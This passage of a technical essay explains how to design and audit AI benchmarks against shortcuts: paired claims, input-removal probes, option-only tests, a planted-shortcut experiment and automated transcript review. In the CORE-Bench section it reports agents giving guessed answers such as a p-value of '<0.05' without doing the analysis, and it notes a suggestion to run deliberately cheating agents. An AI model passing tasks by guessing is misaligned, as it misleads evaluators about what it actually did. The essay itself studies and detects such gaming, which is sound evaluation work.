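Chance accuracy is close to zero here, compared with 25% for pairs of yes/no questions. The systems also get both copies right slightly more often than they would if their errors were independent, which is the opposite of the pattern in NoCha. A model that always falls back on the same answer gets exactly one question right in each true/false pair. Because no fallback answer is right for an invented name, the model tends to get both copies wrong when a passage is hard to process.

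Invented values also avoid conflicts with facts the model learned in training. In a separate test, Zhong and colleagues edited passages to contradict well-known facts, such as the location of a famous landmark. Qwen3-4B's answers matched the edited text 84.7% of the time and the original fact 11.9% of the time.

But the invented value can itself be a shortcut. If it is the only made-up name in the passage, a program that returns the strangest word would get both copies right without understanding the question. Pairing can't expose this shortcut because the strangest word is the correct answer in both copies. Adding other invented names to both copies would expose it. The shortcut matters more in a long haystack than in these short passages, because finding the odd word would replace most of the search.

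### Wording, cost and visible partners

When a true claim and a false claim share a haystack, any systematic difference in their wording can reveal which is true. An example pair on NoCha's website concerns a character trying to work out what kind of portal a key opens. The true claim begins "Despite her skills" and says she is unable to, while the false one begins "By using her skills" and says she is able to. One pair like this is harmless, but if true claims often described surprising failures, a model could learn to pick them without reading the book.

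Model-written claims may provide a stronger cue. To train their readers, Karpinska and colleagues gave them false claims written by a language model, asked them for true counterparts, and kept the good pairs. About 30% of NoCha's pairs contain one model-written claim, so a model that recognizes machine prose could call those claims false, although the researchers edited some of them. Testing models on the claims without the book would show how much such cues raise accuracy.

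Models can write both claims for $0.05 each, compared with $1.70 for each of NoCha's human-written claims, according to Pham and colleagues. When they gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a whole book and asked for pairs, only 27% of the claims they checked were free of errors. Some claims labeled false were true, and 15% of all the claims contained quotations or chapter numbers that revealed where to look. Writing the claims from chapter outlines instead raised the error-free share to 83%.

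Training on these claims raised the pair accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 27.9% to 76.0% on new claims from the same generator, but only from 16.5% to 32.2% on NoCha. Pham and colleagues attribute the smaller gain on NoCha to its human-written claims, which contain details that chapter outlines often omit. The model may also have learned how the generator phrases false claims. Testing it without the books would separate the two explanations.

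Pairs also require more samples for the same precision. TS-Haystack's 150 test samples per task and length would make 75 pairs, and a model that guesses at random would usually score between 15% and 35% on them. Each extra sample is another long input to run, and Karpinska and colleagues spent about $8,000 running the closed models.

Reporting the scores for each answer separately takes less work than building pairs, and it still shows when a model always gives the same answer. For example, in PRELUDE, which doesn't use pairs, models judge whether an invented backstory for a character is consistent with the novel. Without the book, o3-mini had an F1 score of 68.8 on the consistent backstories and 38.2 on the contradictory ones. Always answering "consistent" would score about 71 and 0, so the 68.8 is not evidence of knowledge of the novel. But separate scores don't hold the subject constant,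 so a model can still do well on both by learning which topics tend to go with which answer.

Pairs work only if the model sees one member at a time. A model that sees both claims and infers that exactly one is true can get half of the pairs right by guessing, twice the usual chance score. It can also compare the claims to find the detail it has to check. Comparing two versions of a haystack helps even more, because they differ only in the needle. Designers therefore have to run the two members in separate conversations. If they also train models on the benchmark, they should keep both members of a pair in the same split. Otherwise a model could recognize a test claim as a near-copy of a training claim and give the opposite answer.

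## Auditing a finished benchmark for remaining shortcuts

Pairing works best when designers plan for it from the start. An auditor of an existing benchmark can instead remove part of each input and measure how far the score drops. A model that still does well without the evidence must be getting the answer from something else.

### What each removal can show

| What the model receives | What a high score would show |
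|---|---|
| The question alone | Its wording, a common answer or outside knowledge is enough for a good guess |
| The answer options alone | The correct option differs recognizably from the others |
| The haystack in shuffled order | The model doesn't need the original order |
| The haystack without the needle | Something else in the sample, such as a seam, gives the answer away |

Removing the needle is the most direct test, but the auditor has to decide what to put in its place. For example, a TS-Haystack recording might contain five inserted bouts of walking, with a question asking how many there are. Restoring the original background removes any seams along with the walking, while replacing each bout with sitting, blended in the same way, leaves them in. The correct answer is zero in both versions, so a model that answers "five" only in the second is counting insertions.

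A high score on a reduced input, such as the answer options without the passage, shows that a benchmark has a shortcut but not that a model uses it on the full input. A model that can guess from the options may still rely on the passage when it is included. A model uses the shortcut if its answers follow the cue even when the evidence is also available.

A low score on reduced inputs is weak evidence that there is no shortcut, because the model may not have learned to use it. GPT-5.4 has not trained on TS-Haystack's samples, so it might fail on a reduced input that ChatTime could learn to answer from. Kaushik and Lipton avoided this problem in their study of reading comprehension by training models on the reduced inputs.

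### Five probes of one benchmark

*LongSocialBench* (Liu, Hakkani-Tür and colleagues, 2026) tested off-the-shelf models on reduced inputs. The benchmark has 1,462 multiple-choice questions about 94 complete discussions from Hacker News, Stack Exchange and Reddit, with a median length of about 73,000 tokens. The evidence is part of the original discussion. The question writers followed rules against shortcuts, such as giving all four options parallel wording and basing the wrong ones on plausible misreadings.

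| What the model receives | Average accuracy of 18 models | Points above chance (25%) |
|---|---|---|
| Options only | 31.5% | 6.5 |
| Title and opening post only | 35.4% | 10.4 |
| Question only | 38.0% | 13.0 |
| All comments, shuffled | 40.4% | 15.4 |
| Full discussion | 43.9% | 18.9 |

Liu and colleagues conclude that none of the reduced inputs is sufficient. But models beat chance by 13 points with the question alone and by 19 with the full discussion, so the discussion added only about 6 points. This comparison is rough because the probes used subsets of the questions, while the full-discussion score covers all of them. Accuracy also excludes replies without a readable choice, which inflates the score of a model that answers only when it has a good guess.

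Liu and colleagues write that the question-only probe provides only the question. But a model that can't see the options has no basis for picking a letter, so a score of 38% suggests that the models saw the options too. One published example is easy to answer from the question and options alone. In it, a commenter reports that the small software-business owners they know find paid search less and less profitable. The question is which reply gives the same kind of evidence for the opposite conclusion. Only one option describes business owners whose results have held up, so a reader can choose it without seeing the discussion.

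Other questions contain fewer clues to their answers. One asks how many of ten replies to a joke proposal endorse it, object to it or change the topic, and the options are sets of numbers such as five, three and two. With the full discussion, models averaged 50.7% on the paid-search question's category and 40.8% on the counting question's category. Testing models on each category without the discussion would show how much of this difference comes from guessing.

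Shuffling the comments lowered scores by only 3.5 points. Liu and colleagues take the drop as a sign that the models use a discussion's organization, but it is small enough that they may have used it very little. If the shuffled comments kept their reply links, a model could also have used those links to reconstruct much of the thread.

In the fifth probe, models saw the discussion and the question but not the options, and wrote a short answer. Accuracy on the same questions fell by 7.6 points. If models had known some answers and picked at random among four options for the rest, their 43.9% accuracy with options would mean that they knew 25%, and removing the options would have lowered accuracy by about 19 points. The smaller drop suggests that models don't pick at random when they are unsure. They may choose wrong options more often than chance, or they may guess some answers, such as small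 counts, without seeing the options.

### Why a stable ranking is not enough

The 18 models ranked in the same order with and without the answer options (a rank correlation of 1.00), which is good evidence that the multiple-choice format doesn't affect the ranking. The benchmark could still contain shortcuts, though, because a shortcut that helps every model can leave their order unchanged.

Suppose three models find the answer in the text for 20%, 40% and 60% of the questions, and each gets half of the remaining answers from a cue. They score 60%, 70% and 80%. The order is right, but the gaps are half as large as they should be, and the weakest model scores three times what it would by reading alone. The order could stay the same even if no model read the text, as long as the better readers were also better at guessing.

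Removing the options also eliminates only the cues that the options contain. A cue in the question or the discussion affects both rankings equally.

### Answering from the choices alone

A model that picks the right option without seeing the question may have used a superficial cue, or it may have inferred the question from the options. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling.

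BenchMarker tries to separate these cases. It gives three strong models only the options and asks each to reason step by step, choose an answer and guess the question. Another model then judges whether the guessed question means the same as the real one. BenchMarker reports a shortcut only if, by majority vote of the three, the models choose correctly and the guessed question doesn't match. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions, models solved 83% of the questions from the options alone, but BenchMarker found shortcuts in only 6%. When Balepur and colleagues compared possible judges with human labels, GPT-5 did best, agreeing with the labels 82% of the time.

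It makes sense to excuse a model that reconstructs the question in a short test of knowledge, because the model still has to know what can be recycled. It would be a mistake to do so in a long-context benchmark, where even a model that sees the real question is supposed to need the haystack. The long-context counterpart of the 83% figure would therefore be the worrying one.

The shares also need a baseline for luck. If three models guess independently among four options, at least two will be right with probability

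$$3\left(\tfrac14\right)^2\tfrac34 + \left(\tfrac14\right)^3 \approx 16\%.$$

If the models always make the same guess, the share of four-option questions flagged by luck is 25%. With three options, the share is 26% to 33%. BenchMarker found shortcuts in 23% of questions in SocialIQA, which has three options, and in 12% of MMLU and 31% of HellaSwag, which have four. Luck could therefore account for the SocialIQA and MMLU figures, but not easily for HellaSwag's.

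Balepur and colleagues also ran ten models on the complete questions from 12 benchmarks. The models' scores, averaged over the benchmarks, were 73% on the questions with reported shortcuts and 77% on the others. If the models had been relying on those shortcuts, they should have scored higher on the affected questions. Removing those questions did not change the models' ranking, so even a real shortcut in some of HellaSwag's questions would not have shown up in the ranking.

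### Removing the image

In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026) account for luck when auditing benchmarks that ask questions about images. They run each model once with the image and once without it, and compare the two runs question by question. Removing the image is similar to removing the needle, because the text of the question stays the same and only the evidence disappears.

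Degtiarev and colleagues' main test case is MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions. Its designers had already removed questions that models could answer without the image. On each of 303 questions (20.2%), three small models had the same average accuracy with and without the image. Many of these ties are accidental, because three models can produce only four different averages. To estimate how many, the team shuffled the no-image results among the questions 999 times, using the same shuffle for all three models each time. On average, the shuffled data had ties on 17.0% of questions, 3.2 percentage points fewer than the real data ($p = 0.001$).

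Even the excess doesn't necessarily come from shortcuts. All three models were wrong both times on 164 of the 303 questions, and all three were right without the image on only 26. But the excess was largest in science and technology (7.5 points) and mathematics (6.6 points), where knowledge could plausibly replace the image, and there was none in coarse perception.

Refusals can hide a shortcut from this method, because a model that doesn't answer provides no evidence that guessing would have worked. Without the image, GPT-5-nano gave no readable choice on 67.5% of the questions. When Degtiarev and colleagues excluded it, the excess rose to 7.7 points.

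They also found an error in their own pipeline. One check looks for possible mistakes in the answer key by listing questions on which every readable model answer is the same option and the key marks that option wrong. An early version listed only 12 questions because it had filled in model answers from the answer key, which erased most of the disagreements. The corrected version lists 134. These are only candidates for review, since models often make the same mistakes.

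The method did no better than chance on HallusionBench, a set of 951 yes/no questions. The benchmark's designers had labelled which questions depend on the image, and a ranking of the questions by how much the image helped predicted those labels with an AUC of 0.49. Three of TS-Haystack's ten tasks also have yes/no answers, so a similar audit there would need its own validation.

### Planting a shortcut and then breaking it

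An experimenter can test whether a model uses a cue by making the cue and the evidence disagree. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, with small models they trained to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. One model received all the written working so far, while the other, a recursive model, received only the part of the problem it was currently solving.

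In training, the experimenters planted a signal $S$ in the written working that always matched the correct answer. In one version, for instance, an earlier step returned a value equal to the final answer, so a model could copy it and skip the calculation. The recursive model couldn't see the signal. At test, the task looked the same but the signal no longer matched the answer. The shortcut rate is the share of these test examples on which the model $f$ gives the answer that the signal indicates:

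$$R = P\big[f(X) = S\big].$$

| Planted signal | Accuracy while the signal matches | Accuracy after the break | Shortcut rate | Recursive model after the break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value returned by an earlier step | 100.0% | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| Hidden intermediate value | 99.7% | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Combination of distant results | 100.0% | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Combination of results near the answer | 100.0% | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
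| Combination weighted by position | 100.0% | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Odd or even position of the answer | 100.0% | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

All columns except the last describe the model that read the full working. The first accuracy column was measured on new examples, so an ordinary test set from the same generator would not have revealed the failure. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to a bias toward simple rules. If a shortcut fits the training data as well as the intended calculation and is shorter to describe, a model with this bias will learn the shortcut.

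Here the model followed the cue even though it had everything it needed to calculate the answer, whereas a blind baseline shows only that a model can guess from a cue when it has nothing else. Ordinary failure doesn't explain the shortcut rates in the table, because a model that gave random digits would match a one-digit signal only about 10% of the time, far less often than these models did. The test expressions were probably not too hard, since the recursive model had high accuracy on them, although it also had less text to read.

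The experiment shows what models can learn from a perfect signal, but the cues in real benchmarks are usually imperfect. It also doesn't identify which cues a given benchmark contains. Still, anyone with a benchmark's generator could run the same test on a suspected cue. In TS-Haystack, for example, a designer could train a model on recordings where anomalies always come with an extra insertion, then test it on recordings that have the extra insertion but no anomaly.

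### Having a language model look for guessable answers

Input removal requires new runs. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues, 2026) instead uses language models to read the records of completed runs. The benchmarks test agents, models that use software tools to work through a task in many steps. The language model rates each record from 0 (no evidence that guessing could succeed) to 3 (a clear problem that affects whether agents pass).

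The method revealed problems in CORE-Bench, where agents rerun the code from scientific papers and report the results. Some questions ask for a label or a colour from a small set of likely answers. In other cases, agents correctly reported a p-value as "<0.05" without doing the analysis, because papers often report that value.

Mohl and colleagues compared the ratings with human judgements, counting a rating of 2 or 3 as a detection. GPT-5.4 detected 93% of the guessing problems that people confirmed, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 detected 44%. GPT-5.4 also wrongly flagged 14% of the unproblematic records, compared with 6% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The sample had only 19 confirmed problems, and the human graders could see the models' ratings, which may have increased agreement.

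A guessable answer is easiest to spot in an agent's record when the agent tries to guess it. An agent that does all the intended work can therefore make a weak benchmark look sound. Mohl and colleagues suggest also running agents that deliberately look for ways to cheat. For long-context benchmarks, checking these records suits systems like ARTS, whose searches leave a record, better than single-pass models that return only an answer.

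### How much a clean result is worth

Suppose a share $p$ of the records contain a problem and the auditor's method detects each one with probability $s$. The chance of finding nothing in $n$ independent records is

$$(1 - sp)^n.$$

If 5% of records have a problem, an auditor who detects 80% of them needs to check about 73 records to bring the chance of finding none down to 5%. An auditor who detects half needs to check about 118. Mohl and colleagues recommend similar numbers, about 75 records for human graders and 120 for automated ones.

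The same reasoning applies to any probe, but auditors rarely know $s$. They can estimate it by planting examples of a known flaw and counting how many the probe finds. The classifier audit of TS-Haystack's insertions had no such positive control, so its result is hard to interpret. The value of $s$ may be zero for a cue that nobody has thought to test, and the audit will then miss that cue however many samples it covers.
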